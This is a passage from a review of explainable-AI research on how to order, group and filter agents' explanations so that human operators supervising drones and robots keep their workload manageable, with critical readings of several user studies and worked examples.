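- South first: (1.00 × 1) − (0.02 × 36) = 0.28

Starting with the north, which makes the operator change plans twice, is better if these totals are rewards, but starting with the south is better if they measure effort. They are almost certainly rewards, because the learning step makes no sense otherwise. This interpretation also fits the orders that the method produced, in which each of the first four facts changed the expected plan.

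The learned weights do not favour orders with fewer changes of plan. Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the large weight on action distance as confirming that cognitive load rises with the cost of replanning. But nobody measured the cognitive load of the people whose chosen orders were used to learn the weights, and those people apparently preferred orders that caused more replanning. The method learned which orders people prefer, and these are the easiest to understand only if we assume that people prefer whatever is easiest to understand.

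A more likely explanation is that people start with whatever rules out the plan their listener has in mind. Someone who expects the drone to fly north doesn't yet need to know that south is closed. Both papers introduce the method with an example that is consistent with this. Amy wants to go to an outlet, and Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Amy would rather have heard about the holiday first. Her plan changes only once in either order, from the outlet to the park, so total action distance cannot explain her preference, and the timing of the change seems to matter more than the number of changes.

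### The escape-room experiment

Zakershahrak and colleagues collected the training explanations and tested the method online, using a maze that represented a damaged nuclear plant. Any of seven marked places might have become dangerous. In the training phase, participants guided someone out by reporting one place at a time. The researchers recruited 35 people for this phase and used the responses of 21.

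In the test, new participants played the person trying to escape. They received the facts one at a time and then had to give the best safe path, all within four minutes. The facts came in the learned order, in a random order or in order of distance from the starting point. The researchers recruited 163 people and kept 87 responses.

| Result | Learned order | Random order | Order of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
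| Responses | 27 | 48 | 12 |
| Correct path | 26 (96%) | 41 (85%) | 8 (67%) |
| Mental demand | 56.2 | 63.1 | 57.4 |
| Temporal demand | 55.4 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Effort | 54.1 | 59.0 | 66.9 |
| Frustration | 25.9 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| Weighted NASA-TLX, without performance | 41.9 | 52.5 | 58.4 |

The learned order had the lowest weighted workload score, with p-values of .037 against the random order and .016 against the order of distance. The difference from the random order would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for two comparisons, which lowers the threshold to .025. Part of that difference may also come from the weights that participants gave to the scales. The learned order scored 10.5 points lower than the random order on the weighted score, but only 6.6 points lower on a plain average of the four subscales in the table. Even 6.6 points is about as much as workload rose when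 Hardy and Hinkin's participants took on a second task, so the reduction could well be worthwhile.

The differences in accuracy are less certain. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives p ≈ .25 for the learned order against the random order. It gives p ≈ .02 for the learned order against the distance order, but the distance group has only 12 people.

The exclusions are a bigger worry. Zakershahrak and colleagues dropped anyone who failed a check question or took more than four minutes, which removed nearly half of their recruits. If a confusing order slowed people down, this rule removed those who had the most trouble with it. The three remaining groups are very unequal in size, and the paper does not say how many people were excluded from each. Keeping the slow participants and counting them as failures would have avoided the problem.

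Even if the benefit is real, the experiment cannot show what caused it, because the learned order differed from the other two in its changes of plan, its positions on the map and how early it presented the important facts. A more useful comparison would include an order that minimized changes of plan, which was the original idea, and one that followed a simple rule such as "start with the route the person expects". If the simple rule worked as well as the learned order, designers would not need to collect explanations and train a model.

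### Explaining while the plan runs

An agent can also hold some facts back until they matter. In *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), the robot explains its plan in parts while carrying it out, so that people have less to take in at once. The method's three versions differ in what has to make sense at each moment. One concerns the opening stretch of the plan, another whether the plan is the best available, and the third only the next action.

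On the coast, the agent would mention the closed routes when the drone turned west. If the wind later made the drone circle before approaching the platform, the agent would mention the wind only then, so an operator who had already recalled the drone would never have to read about it. But facts can depend on one another. If the strong wind is also why the southern route is closed, the agent may have to mention it at the first turn.

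The researchers tested the method in a simulated rover task. Participants judged a plan as it ran and had puzzles to solve as secondary tasks, which makes this the study of ordering that comes closest to monitoring. They rated the spread-out explanations as less demanding than the baselines. However, participants could leave a puzzle while they read without the puzzle changing, which is not true of a second boat that is still moving.

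This kind of explanation suits an operator who supervises a running plan better than one who must approve a plan before it starts. An operator choosing between Plan A and Plan B needs to know before the launch that drone 4 can stay for only ten minutes. If the agent waits until the drone is over the platform to mention this, the operator has less to read when deciding but more to fix afterwards. The agent must therefore present any facts that could change the decision at the start, and can leave only the other details for later.

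Each message can also interrupt the operator. An agent that splits ten facts into ten messages may lower the operator's workload at any one moment but make them look away from the map ten times. Designers can limit these interruptions by having the agent hold a message until the operator has finished with an alert, provided that the drone's next action can also wait.

### Starting with the general point

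In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) arranged explanations in a hierarchy. The agent starts with a general fact and adds details only until the person understands why it is not doing what they expected. In their scenario, a robot explains its plan to someone trapped in an office building damaged by an earthquake. The robot can say "The power is out" to explain both a locked door and a lift that no longer works, and leave out the details if that is enough.

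The experiment, which the researchers call a scavenger hunt, compared this method with the progressive and spread-out ones. The researchers recruited 68 people online and used 54 responses across ten scenarios. After each explanation, participants had to work out the next action in the plan. They also judged whether the robot was behaving as expected. The researchers had inserted random actions, so participants had to question some actions to do well. Of the 36 actions, three were truly questionable.

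| Result | Hierarchical | Spread over the plan | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions that participants questioned, on average | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Facts per explanation, on average | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Seconds to compute the explanation, on average | 25 | 43 | 36 |

The hierarchical method also had the lowest ratings for mental and temporal demand, and Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report significant differences between the three methods. The number of questioned actions is especially relevant to monitoring. People who received progressive explanations questioned about seven actions when only three deserved it, an average of at least four false alarms each. An operator who did this on the coast would keep interrupting sound plans.

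Most of the advantage of the hierarchical explanations could come from brevity, because they contained fewer than half as many facts as the others. The experiment does not separate the effect of arranging facts in a hierarchy from that of leaving facts out. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the hierarchy by showing another group the same four or five general facts in a random order. The paper is also unclear about how many people used each method. It gives the accuracy of the hierarchical method as 51 out of 54, but 54 is the total number of responses in the study, and participants also had to try the other two methods.

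Progressive explanation assumes that people replan after each fact. The experiment made this true by requiring participants to work out the next action after every explanation, but the assumption may not hold in other settings. An operator who can see three short facts at once may read them all before thinking about the plan, and their order would then matter much less.

### Ordering the levels themselves

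None of these experiments changed the order of the SAT levels. Their participants received facts about blocked paths or broken lifts, most of which would count as perceived input. Neither the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues surveyed nor the coastal study compared the same levels in different orders. The evidence about which level should come first is therefore indirect.

Research on teaching suggests that order may matter when one part of an explanation depends on another. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood a sorting method better when they learned the simpler task of merging before the sorting that builds on it. The explanations they received made no significant difference. The effect of order would favour giving the perceived input first, then the reasoning, then the projection. But unlike a student, who has to learn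 the whole method, an operator may need only enough information to accept or reject one plan.

The opposite order has an advantage under time pressure. In the earlier invented example, the perceived input takes 6 seconds to read, the reasoning 10 and the projection 14. If a new alert interrupts after 15 seconds, an operator who began with the projection has just finished it, while one who began with the input is still reading the reasoning and has not reached the drone's ten-minute limit. But the operator who began with the projection does not yet know that the wind report behind it is 50 minutes old, and may trust the projection too much.

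For the coastal display, it makes sense to begin with the fact that most directly contradicts the plan the operator probably expects, whatever its level. "West, because north and south are closed" gives both closures in one line, so there is little to reorder. It also states the chosen route first, and an operator who already knows the route has less reason to work out a new plan after each closure. Operators on the coast see the recommendation before they open any explanation, so order may matter less there than in the escape room, where participants had to find the path themselves.

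To test the order, a designer should show every operator the same three levels and change only their sequence. Three levels have six possible orders, but comparing just input first with projection first would answer the most practical question with far fewer operators. Interrupting some alerts halfway would show what operators know under each order when they run out of time. The planted errors should appear equally often in the first and last levels, since people may simply remember whatever they read most recently. After each level, only some operators should have to state the plan they expect. If order affects only that group, the questions are probably causing the replanning.

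## Grouping details to shorten an explanation

A designer can shorten an explanation by grouping details that affect the agent's behaviour in similar ways and giving each group one label. Researchers call such a grouping an abstraction. In the scavenger hunt, "The power is out" covered both a locked door and a broken lift. Unlike reordering, grouping gives the operator less to read, but it also removes detail, so the designer has to decide what to merge.

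Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT have studied this decision for reward functions. An agent uses a reward function to score situations, and it picks the actions that lead to high scores. Suppose the operator on the coast also monitors a ground robot that patrols the shore. The robot gives mud 0 points, dry sand 1, wet sand 9 and a paved track 10, and takes the route with the highest average score. If the operator knows this, they can predict that the robot will follow the firm wet sand near the water instead of cutting across the dunes, and they won't mistake the detour for a fault.

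Many reward functions combine several features of a situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here s is the situation, each φ is a feature such as the firmness of the ground or the distance to the nearest person, and each w is the weight the agent gives that feature. With a dozen features, an operator has a dozen weights to read and compare.

### What hand-made groupings achieved

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, participants reported more workload and understood the reward function less well. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but providing all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other method except direct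 information. When the reward function had many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better participant ratings.

Grouping details offered the best balance between understanding and workload, though not the best understanding. It reduced workload mainly when there was a lot to explain. The robot's four terrain scores are probably few enough for an operator to read without grouping.

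Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports a series of experiments of this kind, some of which varied how many tasks people had to do at once when they received the explanation. The results again suggest a trade-off between giving complete information and keeping workload low, and show that the right grouping depends on the domain, the context and the user. A designer who groups features by hand therefore has to start again for each new job, and has no measure of how good a grouping is.

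### Complexity and distortion

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, took their measure from the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping whatever predicts some other quantity. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) credits the method to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek in 1999 and describes how linguists use it to study the way languages divide up colours and tenses. The method looks for the grouping that makes this expression as large as possible:

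I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

For the robot on the shore, the symbols mean the following:

- X is the detailed feature, in this case the exact terrain.
- Y is the reward.
- Z is the grouped explanation, such as a label on the operator's map.
- I(X;Z) is the complexity of the explanation, meaning how much the label reveals about the exact terrain.
- I(Y;Z) is its informativeness, meaning how much the label reveals about the reward.
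- β is the price of complexity. A high β favours short explanations and a low β favours detailed ones.

Both amounts of information are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the four terrains are equally common, identifying one takes two such questions, so a map with four separate labels has a complexity of 2 bits.

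Sanneman and colleagues also calculate the distortion of each explanation, which is the average squared error when someone predicts the reward as well as possible from the label alone. If the map merges mud and dry sand into "soft ground", the best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for both, so the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

| Labels on the map | Complexity | Predicted rewards | Distortion |
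|---|---|---|---|
| Mud; dry sand; wet sand; track | 2 bits | 0; 1; 9; 10 | 0 |
| Soft ground (mud, dry sand); wet sand; track | 1.5 bits | 0.5; 9; 10 | 0.125 |
| Soft ground (mud, dry sand); firm ground (wet sand, track) | 1 bit | 0.5; 9.5 | 0.25 |
| Wet ground (mud, wet sand); dry ground (dry sand, track) | 1 bit | 4.5; 5.5 | 20.25 |
| One label for everything | 0 bits | 5 | 20.5 |

The labels "wet" and "dry" give the operator almost no information about where the robot will go, even though they sound sensible for a beach and use no more bits than "soft" and "firm". Their distortion of 20.25 is barely lower than that of a map with a single label.

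The information-bottleneck expression gives these two groupings the same value if its only inputs are the four exact rewards. Learning that the ground is wet narrows four possible rewards to two, as does learning that it is soft, so both groupings carry 1 bit about the reward. But one leaves the operator unsure whether the reward is 0 or 1, and the other whether it is 0 or 9. Sanneman and colleagues prefer distortion because it counts large errors as worse than small ones.

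The method can group similar rewards if its inputs show that they are similar. In the research on colour words, each colour's meaning is a normal distribution centred on that colour, so neighbouring colours overlap. The same approach works for the robot. Suppose mud and dry sand are each equally likely to earn 0 or 1 on a given day, and wet sand and the track are each equally likely to earn 9 or 10. "Soft" and "firm" still carry 1 bit about the reward, but "wet" and "dry" now carry none. With β = 0.5, the expression gives:

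- Soft and firm: 1 − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5
- All four labels: 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0
- Wet and dry: 0 − (0.5 × 1) = −0.5

The researchers generated their groupings with *Embo* (2021), a free software package, using a version of the method that puts each input in exactly one group. A designer who does the same should check the squared error of the resulting groups. With only a handful of features and one known score for each, a designer doesn't need the software and can find the two groups with the lowest distortion by sorting the features by reward and trying each place to cut the list.

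*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* states that theory gives little guidance on choosing β, and that a bad choice produces the same representation for every input. In the example, this happens once β exceeds 1, because "soft" and "firm" then score below zero, while a single label scores exactly zero. The easiest solution is to generate groupings for a range of β values and choose among them.

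### Testing the two measures on people

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether complexity predicts workload and distortion predicts understanding. Fifty-one people completed the first and 47 the second, and the researchers kept data from 45 people in each.

In the first experiment, participants saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1, and had to find the short route from start to goal that collected the most reward. Each participant worked with two grids, one where the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square and one where it was random. In the second experiment, each of 122 colours had a reward, and participants crossed a grid collecting coloured samples. One reward function was the amount of blue in the colour. The other divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards.

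The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into between one and eight groups, with one value per group. The researchers included groupings like "wet" and "dry" to vary distortion separately from complexity. Some maps grouped squares by row or column, or colours by how red they were, which added complexity but little information about the reward. Three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible maps for each reward function, and each participant saw one.

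Participants filled in the NASA-TLX for each map and took two tests of understanding. In the feature-ranking test, they ranked the squares or colours by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons found in both the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number found in either. Someone who swapped mud and dry sand but otherwise ranked the robot's terrains correctly would get five of the six true comparisons and add a wrong one, for a score of 5/7, or 0.71.

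The other test, called best demonstration, is the policy-based measure, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Participants drew the route they thought best, and the researchers scored it like this:

score = 1 − (reward of best route − reward of participant's route) / (reward of best route − reward of worst route)

If the best route earns 30, the worst 10 and the participant's 25, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

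The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the rank order of two sets of numbers.

| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, gradual | −0.97 (p < .001) | −0.63 (p < .001) | 0.23 (p = .13) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 (p < .001) | −0.68 (p < .001) | 0.53 (p < .001) |
| Colour, gradual | −0.47 (p < .001) | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = .06) |
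| Colour, in bands | −0.40 (p < .001) | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = .11) |

Part of the −0.97 correlation between distortion and ranking scores follows from how the maps were made, since nobody can learn the order of ten squares from a map that gives them all the same value. The result mainly shows that participants could read what the maps contained, though they apparently found this harder with the colours.

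Complexity predicted workload less well. Only one of the four correlations is significant, and the two colour p-values appear to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people, two-sided tests would give about .11 and .24. A further analysis combined the two reward functions in each experiment and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. In this analysis, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments, by 33.5 points per bit for the grids and 39.4 for the colours. Some scores exceed 300, so the scores are probably sums of the six ratings. If so, each bit added about 6 or 7 points to the raw average, roughly the increase Hardy and Hinkin's participants reported when they also had to watch gauges.

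The tests may have caused part of that increase. Participants could rank every square as tied for first when the map had one group, but had to sort all 25 squares into order when it had eight. An operator on the coast never has to rank the terrain, so the same map might add less work there.

### Why route scores did not follow distortion for the colours

For the colours, route scores did not correlate reliably with distortion, even in the combined analysis (p = .12). Sanneman and colleagues attribute this partly to guessing, because some participants found the best route with a map that had no useful information. Routes had to be nine squares long, and only 70 such routes join opposite corners of the grid. Many of these share most of their squares, so participants could choose carelessly and still get a decent score.

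They also blame the layout. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the squares that participants had to cross. In the colour experiment, participants had to look up each sample's colour on a separate chart, find its value and then apply it to the route. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2024), the conference version of the paper, adds that similar colours may have been hard to tell apart. The experiments cannot separate these explanations from guessing. But the layout explanation fits the nuclear control room experiments, in which operators did better when information appeared beside the component it described.

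The workload scores also suggest that the task mattered as much as the number of bits. For a map with zero bits of information, the fitted score is 80 points for the grids and 156 for the colours, a gap about as large as the increase from two extra bits. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but a designer might reduce workload more by moving a badly placed legend onto the map than by removing one bit of information from it.

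Gradual rewards are plausibly easier to group than irregular ones, since "the closer to the water, the better" covers a whole beach. Sanneman and colleagues see some evidence for this because the ranking correlations were stronger for gradual rewards. But with 45 people, the difference between −0.47 and −0.40 is negligible, and for the grid routes the correlation was slightly stronger for irregular rewards, so the idea needs a better test.

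### Leaving details out altogether

More recently, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) distinguished merging details from removing them in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They used a program that classifies things by logical rules, and treated details as irrelevant if the program still reached corresponding results for every case in a chosen set after the details were merged or removed. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can omit them. If flowers that live in water and flowers that live in mud both need water, the explanation can merge the two habitats into "water or mud".

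This kind of grouping, unlike the robot's "soft ground", causes no error as long as no new case turns up. For example, if every drone on the coast has a working camera, the designer might remove camera status from the explanations. If a camera later fails, the explanations won't show the failure.

In an online experiment, participants studied two examples each of a flower, a mushroom and a cactus, with explanations. They then classified six new specimens of each kind without explanations. One group had studied full explanations, one had studied explanations with merged details, one had studied explanations with details removed, and one had studied explanations with both changes. The merged-details group made fewer errors than the full-explanation group (p = .009), as did the group with both changes (p = .016). The group with both changes also answered faster than the full-explanation group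 (p = .018) and the merged-details group (p = .017).

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that merging improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for the second claim is indirect, because removal alone had no significant effect on speed. The removal-only group had just 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The accuracy results are also fragile, since neither p-value would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible comparisons between groups. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97.

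Answer time is also a rough measure of effort here. The explanations were no longer on the screen, so the times measure how quickly people applied a rule from memory. Nobody filled in a workload questionnaire. The test resembles the work of an operator who reads an explanation once in training and uses it for months, but not that of an operator who reads a new explanation with every alert.

The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how useful they found the explanations, even though their accuracy differed.

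### Choosing a grouping for an operator

Distortion is most useful for discarding bad drafts of a map. If two maps have the same number of labels and one predicts the agent's scores much better, the designer can drop the other before recruiting anyone. This comparison would have ruled out the labels "wet" and "dry" on the shore in a few minutes.

However, averages can hide large errors in rare cases. Suppose wet sand covers 97% of the shore and the other three terrains cover 1% each. Merging mud with wet sand then gives a distortion of only about 0.8, but the map's score for mud is almost 9 points too high. If the operator has to catch the robot's occasional trips into mud, the designer should look at the largest error as well as the average. Complexity is also misleading here. Four separate labels have a complexity of only 0.24 bits because the answer is nearly always wet sand, but a newcomer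 still has to learn all four.

An explanation with low distortion closely matches the agent's own scoring, but that scoring can still be wrong. If a storm has made the wet sand impassable and the robot still gives it 9 points, an operator who sees "firm ground: 9.5" is less likely to notice the error than one who sees a separate score for wet sand. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* acknowledges that some researchers would avoid approximate explanations altogether, but points out that many systems currently offer no explanation at all. For the coastal robot, a designer can reduce the risk by showing the groups first and letting the operator open each one to see its terrains and their scores.

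Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers could start from the highest acceptable workload, find the complexity that corresponds to it and then minimise distortion at that complexity. Their data do not yet show which complexity corresponds to a given workload. Even the strongest correlation, 0.53, leaves about 72% of the variation in workload ranks unexplained. Each participant rated only two maps, which is too few to show how one person's workload rises with complexity. A limit based on the average could overload a newcomer and leave an experienced operator without details they could easily handle.

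According to the conference version, simplifying an explanation below some level of complexity could make it harder to interpret and so add work. An operator whose map gives the whole shore an average score of 5 still has to work out why the robot went round the dunes.

Counting bits also leaves out much of what makes monitoring hard. To make their tasks more difficult, Kuo and colleagues used Wood's model of task complexity, which counts the separate actions and cues in a task, the dependencies between actions, and changes in the situation while the person works. The number of bits in an explanation reflects only some of the cues. It also doesn't depend on how familiar the operator is with the labels or how many minutes away the boat is. Participants in both MIT experiments had no time limit and nothing else to watch.

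A designer can find a suitable level of detail by testing the same operators with maps that combine details into two, four and eight groups while alerts keep arriving. The operators should accept or reject the robot's routes, as they would on the job, instead of ranking terrain. The designer should plant errors, including some that involve details the coarser maps merge, and record missed alerts and ratings of mental demand. The best map is the coarsest one that still lets operators catch the errors that matter, and it may differ between new and experienced operators.

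## Explaining several agents to a busy operator

Suppose one operator on the coast supervises twelve agents that each send five explanations an hour, for a total of 60. If each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, as a full sequential review did in the earlier example, reading them takes 50% of the operator's time. At the on-demand average of 18.6 seconds, it takes 31%. Neither figure includes time spent watching the map, comparing plans or talking on the radio.

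The fan-out model uses a similar calculation to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, trace it to Olsen and Wood. It depends on how long a robot can work before it needs attention (the neglect time) and how long the person then spends on it (the interaction time):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

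If each agent needs 30 seconds of attention every 12 minutes, the fan-out is 720 / 30, or 24 agents. At 18.6 seconds, it is 38. Cummings and colleagues later added the time that robots spend waiting while the operator deals with other problems and works out what is going on. This reduced the number of vehicles an operator could manage by between 36% and 67%. The same reductions would cut the 24 agents to between 8 and 15. This is only a rough guide because the reductions come from other tasks, but it suggests that twelve agents could already be too many.

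### When explanations arrive together

If one explanation arrived exactly every minute, the operator could read for 30 seconds and then watch the map for 30. When explanations arrive at random times, some arrive while the operator is still reading another one. Queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = (arrivals per second × average squared reading time) / (2 × share of time free)

With the sequential display, the wait is (1/60 × 900) / (2 × 0.5), or 15 seconds. With the on-demand display, the reading time varies with the levels the operator opens. If the operator decides on each level independently, the average squared reading time is about 414 and the wait is about 5 seconds. On-demand explanation cuts the reading time by 38% but the waiting time by two-thirds. The wait also grows faster than the number of agents. With the sequential display, it is 45 seconds for 18 agents,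 and with 24 agents the operator can never catch up.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the agents send their explanations independently, and a change in the wind affects every drone in the area. If all twelve agents explain their new plans at once, the operator needs six minutes to read everything and reaches the last explanation only after five and a half minutes. By then, a boat that was 15 minutes from the platform has covered more than a third of the distance. Five such bursts an hour produce the same 50% average as one explanation a minute, so a designer who looks only at hourly averages will miss the problem.

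### Several drones explaining themselves at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this problem with simulated search missions. Their display shows a map of the drones on the left and each drone's status and video on the right. Explanations appear automatically because the researchers thought these missions were too urgent for operators to have to request them.

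The study began with a design exercise in which 26 students watched recorded missions. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. The researchers then changed the display and tested it with five new videos, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight crowd workers watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The crowd workers also filled in the raw NASA-TLX, without its physical demand scale.

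| What happens in the video | Median workload |
|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object that it mistakes for a person | 66.0 |
| One drone correctly reports mist | 72.5 |
| Two drones report events at once, one of them wrongly, with minimal explanations | 86.0 |
| Two drones report events at once, one of them wrongly, with detailed explanations | 84.5 |
| Two drones correctly report events at once, and one asks for manual control | 74.0 |

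Workload was highest when two drones reported events at once and one of them was wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that workload rises with the number of autonomous actions and explanations. The experiment cannot separate the effect of actions from that of explanations, because every additional action came with its own explanation and no group saw the actions without explanations. Only about 16 crowd workers watched each video. Workload in the two videos with a single event differed by 6.5 points, so a gap of that size may come from the content of the video or from chance.

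The length of the explanations made almost no difference to workload (86.0 against 84.5). It may have affected awareness, since 64% of the crowd workers understood both events with minimal explanations and 48% with detailed ones. But the groups had about 16 people each, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 18 percentage points in favour of detailed explanations to 50 in favour of minimal ones.

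The most common complaint, raised 22 times, was that things happened too fast. Nineteen of those complaints came up in the three videos with two events. The crowd workers also struggled to check the drones' reports. With a single event, more than 80% of them looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to. In the two videos where one of two drones was wrong, only about 20% reported looking at both drones' videos.

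Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried several layouts to reduce the need to look back and forth:

- A short label beside each drone on the map pairs the event with the action, for example mist with flying lower and slower.
- A single box combines the detailed explanation with the video frames behind the drone's decision. It appears only when the drone's confidence is low. Otherwise, a coloured border on the drone's entry in the side panel shows that it is acting on its own.
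- A blinking controller icon shows that a drone needs a human pilot.

Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the drone that needed a pilot. The final video had two events but a median workload of only 74.0. The researchers attribute this to participants not having to move between the map and the video. That is plausible, but both drones in that video were also right, which could have made it easier to follow. Everyone saw the improved display, so the study does not show how much any of the layouts reduced workload.

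A few people looked at the video frames in the explanation box instead of the live video. Those frames are the ones that led the drone to its decision, so if it has mistaken a ball for a person, a still picture may not be enough to reveal the mistake. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the false report of a person in the first video. A layout that reduces attention switching should therefore still let the operator open the live video from the same place.

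### Alerts that show where to look

Bahodi and colleagues varied the number of robots without changing how often problems occurred. They asked 22 people, mostly students, to keep simulated robots on their planned paths, and analysed the results of 21. Each person worked with three robots and with six, with and without warning icons in a list beside the map. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray. If the participant did nothing, the robot either corrected itself or stopped after six seconds.

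Problems occurred at the same rate with three robots as with six, so the larger group only gave people more places to look. With warnings, participants brought stray robots back about as quickly with six robots as with three. Without warnings, they took about one second longer with three robots and two seconds longer with six. With six robots, the median number that stopped was two without warnings and zero with them.

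Participants reported a higher load with six robots than with three, and a lower load with warnings than without. The researchers used a short questionnaire on cognitive load instead of the NASA-TLX, so designers can't compare the size of these effects with scores from other studies. On a real coast, twice as many robots would probably also cause twice as many problems, so the load would increase more than it did in the study.

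More than half of the participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back, and some felt they had lost their overview. This did no harm in the experiment because the warnings were always right and nothing else on the map mattered. But an operator on the coast who watched only the list of warnings would miss a second boat that no agent had detected. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which would draw their eyes to where they should be watching.

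A warning icon shows the operator which robot needs attention, but not why. In this task the reason was always obvious, because the robot had left its path. When a drone abandons a search, the operator still has to read something to find out why, but the icon lets them choose which drone to read about first.

### Filtering and combining messages

A system can also reduce the number of explanations that reach the operator. HAExA, a software architecture for explaining groups of remote robots, puts an assistant program between the robots and the operator. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues tested a fixed filter with simulated delivery drones. Each drone gives its explanations a priority, and the assistant shows only those above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold beforehand and cannot change it during the run.

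Twenty-seven students watched the simulation. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them and eight saw a filtered set. In the final scene, which had ten drones, students who saw every explanation agreed more strongly than the filtered group that there was too much detail (medians of 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5, p = .044). But they also tended to agree more that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (medians of 4 and 3, p = .058). Neither result is conclusive, because each of these groups had only eight students.

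In a later version, the filter adapts to the number of explanations waiting. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, describe how it works:

1. A drone produces an explanation only when its beliefs or its plans have changed by more than a set amount.
2. If the change is large, the drone produces a contrastive explanation, which says why it did one thing instead of another. For example, it is flying to package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1.
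3. The assistant corrects inconsistencies between the drones' accounts and counts the explanations.
4. Above a low threshold, it shortens contrastive explanations by leaving out the comparison. Above a middle threshold, it reduces the number of explanations instead. Above a high threshold, it does both.

Ninety volunteers watched videos of the simulation in three groups of 30. One group had the fixed filter, another had the adaptive filter, and the third had the adaptive filter with contrastive explanations.

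| Result | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that ten drones were not overwhelming (1 to 5) | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Average estimate of the number of unexpected events (true number: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

On the question about being overwhelmed, only the first and third groups differed significantly (p = .005). Even the third group averaged below the midpoint of the scale, so on average its members still found ten drones too much to follow, although watching was their only task. The experiment used no workload questionnaire, and this question is the closest substitute.

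The estimates of unexpected events are harder to interpret. People with the fixed filter may have missed events because they were overwhelmed, or because the filter had removed the messages about those events. If the filter removed the messages, it hid events that an operator would need to know about.

Both filters can fail when an agent misjudges a situation. If a drone mistakes a hostile boat for a fishing vessel, it will give its explanation a low priority, and the fixed filter will hide it from the operator. The adaptive filter removes the most messages when the most is happening, but the number of messages is a poor guide to how hard they are to deal with. An operator can absorb twelve messages about the same wind more easily than one about a suspicious boat, which can take minutes. A designer should at least keep the filtered messages in a list that the operator can open, and test the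 filter with errors that the agents rate as unimportant.

When several messages share a cause, combining them is safer than dropping some. The AIM system presents explanations as a narrative and prunes it to what the operator needs. In the coastal example, it would receive reports that the wind has risen, five drones have lost range, two plans have become impossible and Plan A has switched to a surface vessel. The pruned narrative could be "Stronger wind has ruled out the drones, so Plan A now uses vessel 5." The operator would read one explanation instead of several and still see why the plan changed.

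The pruning depends on a correct estimate of what the operator already knows. If the system wrongly treats the wind report as seen, it may leave out the wind, and the operator then has to work out why every drone has changed course. None of the experiments discussed here tested pruned narratives. A useful test would measure how long operators take to find the cause with the full narrative, a correctly pruned one, and one that wrongly leaves out a step.

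### Predicting where attention will go

In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle start from the observation that leaving out an explanation can also add work. A passenger in an automated car has to process any explanation, even one they already know. But if the car brakes unexpectedly without explanation, the passenger may search the road for the reason.

Their system predicts this search with SEEV, a model of visual attention named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. People are more likely to look at something if it stands out, they expect it to change and it matters to them, and less likely if looking takes effort. The system then chooses at each moment whether to explain now, explain later or say nothing. It finds the strategy with the lowest expected workload using a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of choices when their consequences are uncertain.

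As a simplified example of the rule, suppose a drone turns back, an explanation takes 5 seconds to read, and an operator who wonders why will spend 20 seconds searching the map. Explaining takes less attention on average if the chance of a search is above 25%. For an operator who has seen drones turn back for fuel all week, the chance might be 10%, so the system should not explain. Timing also matters, because an operator may forget an early explanation before the drone turns.

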